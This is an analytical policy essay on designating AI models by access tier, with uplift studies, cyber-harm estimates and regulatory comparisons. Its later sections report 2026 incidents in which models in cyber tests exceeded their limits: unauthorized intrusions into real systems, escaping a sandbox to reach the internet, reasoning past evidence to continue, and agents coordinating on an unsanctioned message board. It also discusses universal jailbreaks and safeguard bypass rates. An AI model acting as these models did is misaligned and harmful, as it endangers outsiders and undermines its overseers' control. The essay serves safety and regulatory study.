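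Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small handicap and a large advantage. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

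For the core sequence, the pooled estimate was 1.32. With a base rate of 6.6%, that means about two extra successes per hundred novices, so c would be closer to 2% than to 100%. But vetted biology customers are professionals, and the trial provides little evidence about what a malicious professional could do. It is better evidence of what an ordinary public user would gain from a complete jailbreak.

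The estimate is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and 2026 models are more accurate. Bad advice therefore held the novices back, along with their lack of hands-on skill, and the same trial with a current model might find a larger effect.

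In February, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had already reported an uplift on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study used ten people without science backgrounds for most of the written questions and 47 with science and programming experience for the coding tasks. The gap between these results and Hong's shows why a benchmark score can't simply be used as c in the formula. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such evaluations are from estimating real-world risk.

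For the public tier, c also depends on persistence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models safeguards as a delay for attackers. Suppose a project needs 300 answers from a model and an attacker can use ten a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If red teamers find that getting 300 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 90 days. The developer then estimates how many attackers would keep going that long. This method suits novices, defined in the paper as having little experience and less than $30,000, but not vetted users, who have far fewer safeguards to get past.

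### A published estimate for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating every term in the formula. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides that cost among ten kinds of attack and five classes of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states. It then estimates how much a model as strong as Mythos Preview would add to that cost. In tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts.

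How much of that added harm occurs depends on how the developer releases the model. For each class of attacker, the paper's exposure score starts with the chance of getting access, multiplied by the share of the model's capability that remains, how heavily the attacker can use it, and the chance of escaping detection. An allowance for leaks is then added. Unfiltered public access is set at 1.

| Release | Exposure, low-skilled attackers | Exposure, states | Added harm per year |
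|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, the filtered public version does more than 120 times as much harm as the vetted one. But the authors acknowledge that the exposure scores are their own guesses, so the figures don't settle whether the public tier produces most of the risk. The authors stand firmly behind only one result, that unfiltered public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year even if total cybercrime is as low as $100 billion.

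The comparison between tiers depends most on the guess about safety filters. The published model assumes that filters leave attackers with about half of their exposure, which is far more pessimistic than the invented example. The vetted version's $0.32 billion is about 0.5% of the figure for unfiltered public access, so the public version would do less harm than the vetted one if filters cut exposure to below 0.5% of its unfiltered level. The published model therefore has a tipping point too, and nobody knows whether Fable is above or below it.

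Most of the estimated harm also has little to do with the skills that make Mythos unusual. About 73% comes from phishing, business email fraud, and common malware and ransomware. By the authors' figures, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm. The remaining $18 billion comes from serious break-ins at companies. Applying the exposure scores to that part alone gives about $9.9 billion for the filtered public version and $0.16 billion for the vetted one. The public version's figure is still about 60 times higher, but again only if filters are as weak as the authors assume.

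The table compares alternative releases of one model, but Anthropic offers two tiers at once. Adding the filtered and vetted rows would count some attackers twice, because a criminal who gets what he needs from the public tier has no reason to break into the vetted one. The vetted tier therefore adds less risk than its row shows, except from attackers whom the public safeguards stop.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine more detailed models of particular attacks. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of them. The nine security experts asked for estimates disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. The public tier's total depends heavily on those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions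 at this stage.

### A few very bad cases

The worked example gives every harmful use the same cost, but real attacks vary enormously in cost. Suppose an ordinary harmful use costs $1 million and a catastrophic one costs $10 billion. If one harmful use in 1,000 is catastrophic, the average cost per harmful use is about $11 million, and catastrophic uses account for about $10 million of that.

Which tier is riskier can then depend almost entirely on who causes the disasters. Suppose that one harmful use in 1,000 is catastrophic in the vetted tier, but only one in 100,000 in the public tier, because the people who cause harm there are less skilled. The average cost of a harmful use in the public tier is then $1.1 million. Even if that tier's safeguards failed for 1% of malicious users and it produced five harmful uses a year, the expected cost would be $5.5 million, half the expected cost of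 the vetted tier's single harmful use.

There is some reason to expect this pattern. In Anterola and colleagues' table, vetting makes states' exposure 90 times that of low-skilled criminals, because a state can create a convincing front company. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, would reserve the least restricted access for "keystone defenders" such as the makers of major operating systems. These defenders have strong security, which makes a break-in less likely, but the proposal also calls them high-value targets for nation states.

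Anterola and colleagues' totals hardly reflect this danger. Attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole nations add only about $10 million a year out of $67.9 billion, because they assume that AI mainly draws newcomers into these attacks and that nearly all of them fail. They do not assume that a model like Mythos would help an experienced state team much. If it did, the vetted tier would matter more than it does in their table. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, so their models don't settle the question.

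### Failures that happen together

The formula treats malicious users as if they succeed or fail independently, but one breach at a security firm could expose all of its accounts. Suppose that, instead of ten compromised accounts every year, the vetted tier has 100 in a single breach once a decade. The expected number of harmful uses still averages 1.0 a year. But a regulator who looked at the nine years without a breach would conclude that vetting worked almost perfectly, and would then face ten harmful uses at once.

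The public tier has a larger version of this problem. If someone publicly posts a universal jailbreak, c may jump from 0.1% to nearly 100%. In the example, the public tier would then produce about 42 harmful uses a month. A 5% chance each year of a jailbreak that lasts one month adds about 2.1 harmful uses to the yearly average, which is about four times the original 0.5 and enough to put the public tier well ahead of the vetted one. Testers who measure the bypass rate in an ordinary month would miss this risk.

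Clymer and colleagues also assume in their basic model that attempts are independent, but they separately simulate a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards fail for everyone. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer who can fix or withdraw the model within one month is therefore fast enough. They say their approach works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly, such as some cyberattacks.

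### Subtracting the benefits

The formula counts the harm a tier causes but not the harm it prevents. In the example, the tier of 10,000 vetted users causes one harmful use a year. If those users also find and fix enough flaws to prevent three, closing the tier would make the world less safe, even though the prevented uses don't make the tier's worst case any less severe.

Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive benefits in their main estimate, then test what happens if AI helps defenders against the most common crimes. If defense cancels half of the added harm from those crimes, the total for public access falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancels all of that harm, about $18 billion remains. Defensive benefits could therefore greatly reduce the public tier's risk, but the remaining risk would not be small.

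Benefits are harder to attribute to a single tier. When a Mythos user fixes a flaw in a web browser, the fix also protects people from attackers who use Fable, or no AI at all. Part of the vetted tier's benefit would then appear as lower harm from the public tier, and a regulator who measured each tier separately could easily miss that part.

### When nobody means any harm

A model can also do damage without a malicious user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In a separate UK government test, Mythos 5 took several unauthorized actions online. In every case the testers had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards.

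This kind of harm depends on how many sessions there are, how often the model misbehaves in one, whether anything stops it, and how much damage it does, but not on the malicious share. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, Anthropic expected them to be similarly well behaved. The public tier is therefore at a large disadvantage because it has far more sessions. With 10 billion public sessions a year and 10 million vetted ones, the vetted tier would need a rate of harmful incidents 1,000 times higher to match the public total.

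The rate might really be much higher there, because vetted users ask the model to attack things, give it the tools to do so, and turn off classifiers that might have caught misbehavior. The summer's incidents fit that explanation. But Anthropic noted at Fable's launch that general availability had opened new ways for misbehavior to cause harm. By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the incidents.

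Anthropic's August risk report also expresses this danger as a sum. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for each kind of misbehavior the company multiplies its probability, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz agrees that this formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can calculate the result. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyber risks out of its main threat models, since hacking is where Anthropic's tiers differ most.

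### When each tier is the better measure

The bypass rate at which the public tier produces more risk than the vetted one depends on how large the vetted tier is and how much worse its harmful uses are. The table below keeps the other invented numbers from the example.

| Vetted users | Equal harm per use | Vetted uses 10 times worse | Vetted uses 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
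| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

If more malicious public users than this obtain the capability, the public tier accounts for more expected harm. The public tier is therefore usually the better measure for fraud, common ransomware and other crimes in which many people each do limited damage, especially if the vetted tier has only a few hundred users. The same is true if a jailbreak that others can copy is at all likely.

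The least-restricted tier is the better measure if public safeguards rarely fail, the vetted tier has grown to thousands of people, and the most dangerous attackers are skilled enough to get into it. Attacks on power grids may meet these conditions, as may a biological weapon made by trained scientists, although Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify biological risk. For harm on that scale, a regulator might reasonably give the worst case more weight than the average, since it could not wait for a disaster to correct its estimate.

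The size of the vetted tier is the easiest of the numbers behind the table to get, because a regulator can ask the developer for it. The bypass rate is much harder to get, because there is no simple way to convert the hours testers spent on Fable into the share of malicious users who would succeed.

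## Should staff, evaluators and government clients count as tiers?

Developers keep versions of their models that customers cannot buy, and some of these refuse very few requests. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training that makes a model decline requests. OpenAI runs hacking tests on models with reduced refusals and no production classifiers to estimate their maximum capability. A regulator who designates a model by its least-restricted tier has to decide whether such versions count, and either decision creates problems.

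### Why counting every version removes the tiers from the rule

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. On a test of hacking ability, each public tier scores 20 out of 100, and each company's staff have an unfiltered version that scores 85. The first developer also sells vetted security firms a version that scores 80, while the second sells only its public tier. If only customers' versions count, the first model's designation depends on a score of 80 and the second's on a score of 20. If staff versions also count, both designations depend on a score of 85, even though only the first developer sells a version that writes exploits.

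The same thing would happen with almost any pair of models, because a developer's staff can run every version its customers can, and usually others too. The highest score among all versions would then be the underlying model's score without restrictions, so safeguards, vetting and limits on the number of users would no longer affect the result. The least-restricted-tier rule would become a capability rule, which sorts models by what their weights can do.

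A capability rule may still be good. The EU's classification already ignores safeguards, and the danger from stolen weights doesn't depend on which versions were on sale. But supporters would have to defend the rule on those grounds, not by pointing to a permissive tier, because the rule would treat a company with no trusted access program the same.

Excluding internal versions keeps the rule about tiers, but it requires a definition of "internal". The contractors who chatted with versions of Anthropic's models that had no biology classifiers were neither employees nor ordinary customers. Anthropic also gives its cyber evaluators and some early-access partners access with reduced safeguards, partly for testing and partly for defensive work, and one organization could easily be doing both.

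### The testing incidents of 2026

The strongest reason to count non-public versions is that several of them affected outsiders in 2026. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model took actions that nobody had authorized. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was among the 35 runs of GPT‑5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it.

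AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access. It accepts that its choices enabled the behavior to some degree, and its technical report lists five possible factors. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit limits on what the models could do online.

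The missing classifiers help explain why nothing blocked the actions, but not why the models attempted them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

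AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. For Mythos 5, the tested configuration may differ little from the version Anthropic's partners use, which Anthropic says also runs without cyber safeguards. The partners' terms, monitoring and network access may differ from AISI's, but a regulator who counted the partners' version as a tier and ignored AISI's would be treating two very similar versions differently.

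In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems, and by September it had added a fourth. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, and the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models in the first three lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

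Reduced safeguards contributed to those three, since Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which also ran without the usual cyber safeguards, but Anthropic has not studied that incident in the same depth. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

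These incidents were rare. The first three came from six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four. But a developer may run such tests many thousands of times, so even a very low rate per run can produce an incident.

In OpenAI's case, models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal hacking test in July. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and left off its production classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). The models also lacked the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, according to its technical report. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Unlike the models in the British and Anthropic tests, these had no open path to the internet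 and found their own way to reach it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly attributes the incident to the reduced safeguards, calling it evidence of what highly capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". It also describes problems that began earlier. Agents had started leaving each other unauthorized messages during training in May. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that evaluation group and a contractor from Redwood Research, also describes agents coordinating over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

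### The argument about closed doors

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote Toh in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* and argue that development and testing need their own legal rules. They doubt that companies will slow down voluntarily, because each fears that a rival will race ahead. They also point out that every sandbox, the isolated computer environment used for a test, has weaknesses that a capable enough model might find.

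MacCarthy and Beier say that the models involved had not been released to the public. That was true of the research model that led the break-in, but GPT‑5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on general release on July 9, during OpenAI's tests. The public could use Sol, but not with its refusals reduced. A law that covered only unreleased models would therefore have missed some of the activity that worries them.

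Their argument supports rules for testing, but it less clearly supports counting test versions toward a designation. Because the hole was in OpenAI's sandbox, putting Sol in a stricter category would have helped only if that category required secure testing. A legislature could impose that duty directly on anyone who tests a powerful model. The Australian government has looked at a similar duty. After an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, a government agency, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It recommends considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behavior.

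The main objection to counting evaluators' versions is that it would discourage testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, so evaluators may need a version without refusals or classifiers. It also notes that companies often agree to outside testing that no law requires. If lending an evaluator an unfiltered version could put a model in a stricter category, a developer could avoid this by lending only the public version, or nothing, and the regulator would know less about the models it most needed to understand.

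Evaluators' access is already limited. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another testing organization, Apollo Research, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A penalty would not have to be very large to limit access further.

This objection is weaker if staff versions count too. In the earlier example, the staff version has already set the designation at 85, so giving an evaluator access to it doesn't change the designation. The disincentive is strongest under a rule that counts outside evaluators but not staff, because letting outsiders test the model could then raise its designation. A regulator who wants more outside testing should count both or neither. Counting both still turns the rule into a capability rule, and evaluators might face their own paperwork.

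### Staff

The case for counting staff is that they often get the strongest model first, with the fewest restrictions. They can do harm by accident, and they might also misuse a model deliberately or have their accounts stolen. After the July incidents, Anthropic began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it now requires in its own tests.

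The case against counting staff access as a tier is that nearly every developer has a less-restricted version for staff, so counting it doesn't help a regulator tell models apart. The developer also employs the users and owns the computers, so it can watch what the users do and dismiss them, which it can't do with a customer's employees. Finally, staff access fits poorly with the idea of a tier as something a developer offers on defined terms.

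California's SB 53 makes roughly this distinction. It doesn't count staff use as deployment, but it still requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of that use and regularly send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The EU's position depends on whether the model is already on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but CMS notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Once the public version is on the market, the staff version is probably legally part of the same model, so the provider's duty to manage risk plausibly covers staff use too.

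A model that only staff use could fall outside the European duties, unless it does work essential to a product or affects people's rights. The research model behind the Hugging Face incident might be an example, if it came from its own pre-training run. The least-restricted-tier rule is also not much help with such a model, because it was designed to choose between versions and there may be only one.

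### Outside evaluators

An evaluator holds an unfiltered version outside the developer's premises, sometimes on its own systems. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests that one contractor built. Charnock and colleagues also note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risks with measures such as temporary accounts that expire automatically.

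The argument against counting evaluators as a tier is that they inspect the model rather than use it as customers. Their access is for a limited purpose and usually a limited time, and regulators use their findings to decide which category the model belongs in. If that access counted as a tier, the inspection itself could change the category.

SB 53 accepts this reasoning, since its definition of deployment leaves out access given mainly for evaluation.

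Under the European code of practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Act's exclusion for testing before release may cover the evaluators' tests. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so a test that reaches real websites, deliberately or by accident, is less likely to qualify. It also offers little protection to someone testing a model already on sale, as AISI did in July.

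A developer can place conditions on evaluators without a regulatory designation. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them after asking every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, including a sealed sandbox by default, written limits on what the model may do, and live monitoring that can stop a run. Evaluators must also check that the task can be solved, since a model that can't complete its task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

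### Government safety institutes

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are evaluators, so the same arguments apply. Both received GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), but vetted customers were getting it too, so it would count as a tier even if the institutes had not received it. Their access affects the rule's outcome only when they get something no customer has.

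One reason to treat a government institute differently is that the government may give it more protection, more expertise and a legal duty to the public. But AISI, a public body, lost control of a test in July. To its credit, it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and reported it in detail. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which seems a better safeguard than relying on who runs the test.

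SB 53's exclusion depends on an evaluator's purpose, so it treats a government institute and a private laboratory the same. Under the American executive order, officials test a model to decide whether it is a covered frontier model, so counting their own copy as the least-restricted tier would make the test circular. The order's reference to the government and "other trusted partners" does not settle whether government access counts as a tier, because an agency might test a model first and then use it for daily work.

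Foreign institutes are in a weaker position. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the unpublished August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI also has no guarantee that a developer will send it the next model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. A rule that counted AISI's access against a developer would further strain an already fragile arrangement.

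### Military and intelligence clients

A military or intelligence agency that uses a model for its own operations is a client, even if it calls the first few months an evaluation. There are good reasons to count its access as a tier. It may want the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into an adversary's networks, and may pay for extra training that no other customer gets. A leak of a version with those abilities could do more harm than a leak from an ordinary customer.

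However, most designations are meant to protect the public from people who have no authority to cause harm, and an army already has legal powers that a criminal doesn't. Publishing a designation based on a secret version would also reveal something about what that version can do. A civilian regulator might not have the clearance to test the secret version.

The AI Act excludes AI systems that are used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the civilian version of a model would remain covered even if the developer also sold the model to a defense ministry. The exclusion refers to systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to models, so its effect on weights that the two versions share is not entirely clear.

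SB 53's definition of deployment has no similar exception for military customers, so supplying a model for their use would ordinarily count as deployment. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A contract with the Pentagon could therefore be a deployment under SB 53, even though risks from the Pentagon's lawful use of the model would not count as catastrophic risks.

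A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty when the secret version uses the same weights as a commercial one. The regulator can test the commercial version, with safeguards off if necessary, to learn roughly what the shared weights can do. This doesn't work if the developer has trained the secret version further, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to worry.

### One customer, or two weeks

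Suppose a bank pays a developer to train a version of its model on the bank's own software and remove most of the cyber refusals, and only the bank can use that version. It seems disproportionate to let that one contract set the designation for a public model with millions of users, particularly if the version is good only at attacking the bank's unusual systems. The regulator would also learn little about the public model from such a designation, because some of the version's ability came from the extra training.

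But an exception for single customers would be easy to exploit. A developer with thirty customers could give each one a slightly different version and claim to have thirty custom models and no vetted tier. Current law has no such exception, since neither the European rules nor SB 53 sets a minimum number of customers.

A short pilot raises the same problem, but the limit is on time rather than customers. A model can leak on its first day, as Mythos Preview apparently did, so even a two-week pilot carries risk, though the developer may learn things from it that make the later release safer. The European rules contain no grace period for trials, and in California a pilot counts as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

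### Three ways to draw the line

A regulator could avoid arguing over each case by adopting a general test. It could count a version as a tier once enough people use it, once the developer supplies it commercially, or once it can affect people outside the developer. The table applies these tests to the cases above, with an arbitrary threshold of 1,000 users for the first test.

| Who has the version | More than 1,000 users? | Commercial supply? | Can it affect outsiders? |
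|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably, at a large developer | No | Yes, if it can reach outside systems |
| Outside evaluators | Rarely | No, if they only evaluate | Yes, if containment fails |
| Government safety institutes | Rarely | No, if they only evaluate | Yes, if containment fails |
| Military or intelligence client | Possibly, but the number may be secret | Usually | Yes |
| One customer with a custom model | Depends on the customer | Yes | Usually |
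| Customers in a short pilot | Rarely | Usually, even if free | Usually |

Counting users is simple and reflects how much expected harm depends on reach. But it would include a large developer's staff, which brings back the capability rule, and could leave out a small group of customers with the most dangerous version. It also assumes that the users are people. In the July test, AISI's team started 122 runs and the models carried them out. The number of agents and the hours they run may soon be a better measure of exposure than the number of people with a login.

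An effects test comes closest to addressing the concern about what happens behind closed doors, but it is hard to apply in advance. If "can affect outsiders" includes failures of containment, nearly every agent counts, since OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly sealed environment, and the rule again becomes one about capability. If the test includes only versions that someone has deliberately connected to the internet, it would cover AISI's experiment but miss the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, where nobody intended the models to have open access.

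Commercial supply seems the most workable test of what counts as a tier. Regulators can check it through contracts and invoices, and it resembles the test already used in European law. It excludes staff and genuine evaluators, so the rule stays focused on tiers and doesn't penalize testing. It would also have excluded the test versions involved in the summer's incidents, so such versions would need separate duties on containment and reporting.

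The test also needs a broad definition of "supply". A developer could keep an unrestricted model for its own staff, have them use it to attack a client's network with permission, and sell only the report. The client would never use the model but would be paying for its capabilities, so a regulator would probably want to count the unrestricted version even though only staff use it. The European guidelines partly cover this case with their example of internal use that is essential to a service.

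## How would each rule change what developers release, and to whom?

If a regulator counts every version that a developer supplies commercially, the developer can change its model's designation by changing what it sells. It would gain from making the public version milder under the public-tier rule, and from not selling a permissive version under the least-restricted-tier rule. These are predictions, because Europe and California sort models mainly by computing power, which has given developers little reason to rearrange their tiers to change a model's regulatory category. But developers opened and widened vetted tiers in 2026 for other reasons, and their behavior gives some idea of which predictions are plausible.

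### A mild public version and a growing list

Suppose a model enters a heavy category, with costly duties, if it scores 50 or more on a hacking test. The public tier scores 20 and the vetted tier scores 80. Under the public-tier rule, the model stays in the light category because only the public score counts. The developer can expand sales of the vetted-tier version from 50 firms to 5,000 without changing the designation.

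A developer would release a mild public version to avoid regulatory duties only if those duties would cost more than the lost sales. But the public version has to be mild only in the field that the regulator tests. Few Fable sessions triggered a fallback, which suggests that a developer could block most hacking help without losing many ordinary customers. Even moderately expensive duties might then make evasion worthwhile.

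A better defense of the rule, at least for harm by ordinary users, is that it rewards the strong public safeguards regulators want. But those safeguards don't protect the weights from theft, and a list of 5,000 approved firms gives attackers many more logins to target than a list of 50.

Developers already have a commercial reason to lengthen the list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that selective access lets them keep dangerous hacking abilities away from criminals while earning money from those abilities. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once participants had used up their free credits. (Tokens are the word fragments a model processes and generates.) Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version from $8 and $40, about a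 third as much. It is a different model and may be cheaper to run, but Anthropic is clearly selling vetted access as a product.

None of this shows that a developer has evaded anything. The argument also fails for a model whose public version scores above 50, because its developer has the heavy duties regardless of what it sells to vetted customers.

### When does a vetted list become a market?

Evasion matters most if the list gets so long that vetting hardly restricts who can buy. The table gives the list sizes reported in the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), OpenAI's April post on trusted access, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

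| Date in 2026 | Program | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | 12 named organizations, including Anthropic, and over 40 others |
| April 14 | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| June 2 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | About 200 organizations, after adding some 150 in more than 15 countries |
| September 3 | OpenAI, Daybreak | Thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces |

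The companies count differently, so the rows are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures cover all its vetted tiers, and presumably far fewer customers have Daybreak Red, the least restricted tier. One large company might also have several workspaces. Still, Glasswing roughly quadrupled in size in eight weeks, and Anthropic predicted in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

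One possible cutoff is the EU's figure of 10,000 registered business users. Daybreak's 2,000 organizations and workspaces worldwide are well below that. If Anthropic's prediction came true and 200,000 users had vetted access, that would be twenty times the cutoff, though many would be outside Europe.

Membership numbers can overstate how much members use their access. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, studied ten programs that give academics access to frontier AI. In eight or nine of them, the public terms did not clearly show how a researcher could go from winning an award to using it as intended without depending on their institution. Security firms may need fewer approvals than universities, but some of the 2,000 probably use their access very little.

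The membership list can also understate use. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, yet NATO might be a single entry on the list. By September, OpenAI's partners had more than 35 products and services that used its cyber models, and the partners' customers benefit from vetted access without being members.

The terms of entry seem a better test of whether an access list is a market than the number of members. A list looks like a market once the developer sells access at a standard price to anyone who meets published criteria. The first list of Glasswing partners would not have met this test, because Anthropic selected them. OpenAI was moving toward it in April, when it said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and more automated checks. Anthropic followed in October, when it opened its Defense tier to applications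 from security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

A regulator could therefore keep the public-tier rule but treat any tier that meets this test as public. That would close much of the loophole and bring the rule close to the least-restricted-tier rule, since only tiers limited to small, hand-picked groups would not count as public.

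### Would the stricter rule end programs for defenders?

Under the least-restricted-tier rule, a product with only a public tier that scores 20 is in the light category. If the developer also gives 30 security firms a version that scores 80, the whole product moves to the heavy category. Suppose the added duties cost $10 million a year and the security-firm program brings in $3 million. The developer will probably cancel the program, even if it would have prevented $200 million of damage to hospitals and banks, because none of that saving goes to the developer.

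Defensive programs are especially prone to this problem because much of their benefit goes to people who never pay for them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Programs for biologists may be even more prone to the problem because they probably have fewer paying customers.

The prediction looks weak for the largest developers. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidized access, training and support for defenders, and wants them to use the subsidized access within six months. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits in April and another $35 million in August. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but with sums this large, neither company seems likely to abandon its program to save $10 million a year.

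The duties may not increase if the model is already in the top category. Similarly, a new version can leave a model's rating unchanged under a company's own policy. OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.4 High before it added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, so the new version could have raised the rating only by reaching Critical.

The June export controls also offer weak evidence that government intervention does not easily deter vetted-access programs. Anthropic widened access to Mythos in August and again in October, after the controls had ended, rather than closing the program. But officials had let the vetted version return first, so Anthropic may have concluded that a vetted tier was the safer one to offer.

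Deterrence therefore seems most likely for a small developer just below the threshold, or for a narrow research program that earns little. There is no documented case of either.

A developer might replace direct access with a product like Anthropic's Mythos-based code scanner instead of canceling a program. If a regulator judged such a product by what customers could get out of it, it might stay in the light category. The product would suit a hospital that only wants to find and fix flaws in its software. It would be much less useful to a penetration tester or a virologist, who needs to ask questions its designers didn't plan for.

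### Would developers drop public safeguards?

The second prediction about the least-restricted-tier rule is that developers would weaken the public version's safeguards. If the vetted tier scores 80, the model is in the heavy category no matter how much the public version refuses. Safeguards are expensive and annoy customers, so a developer might remove some if they don't affect the model's designation.

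European law already disregards safeguards when classifying a model, and developers have kept them anyway. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative enough to block most cyber work. European providers have a separate duty to reduce risk, and developers everywhere must consider lawsuits, their reputations and their own safety policies. If these reasons are strong enough, developers will keep safeguards even when doing so doesn't earn a lighter designation.

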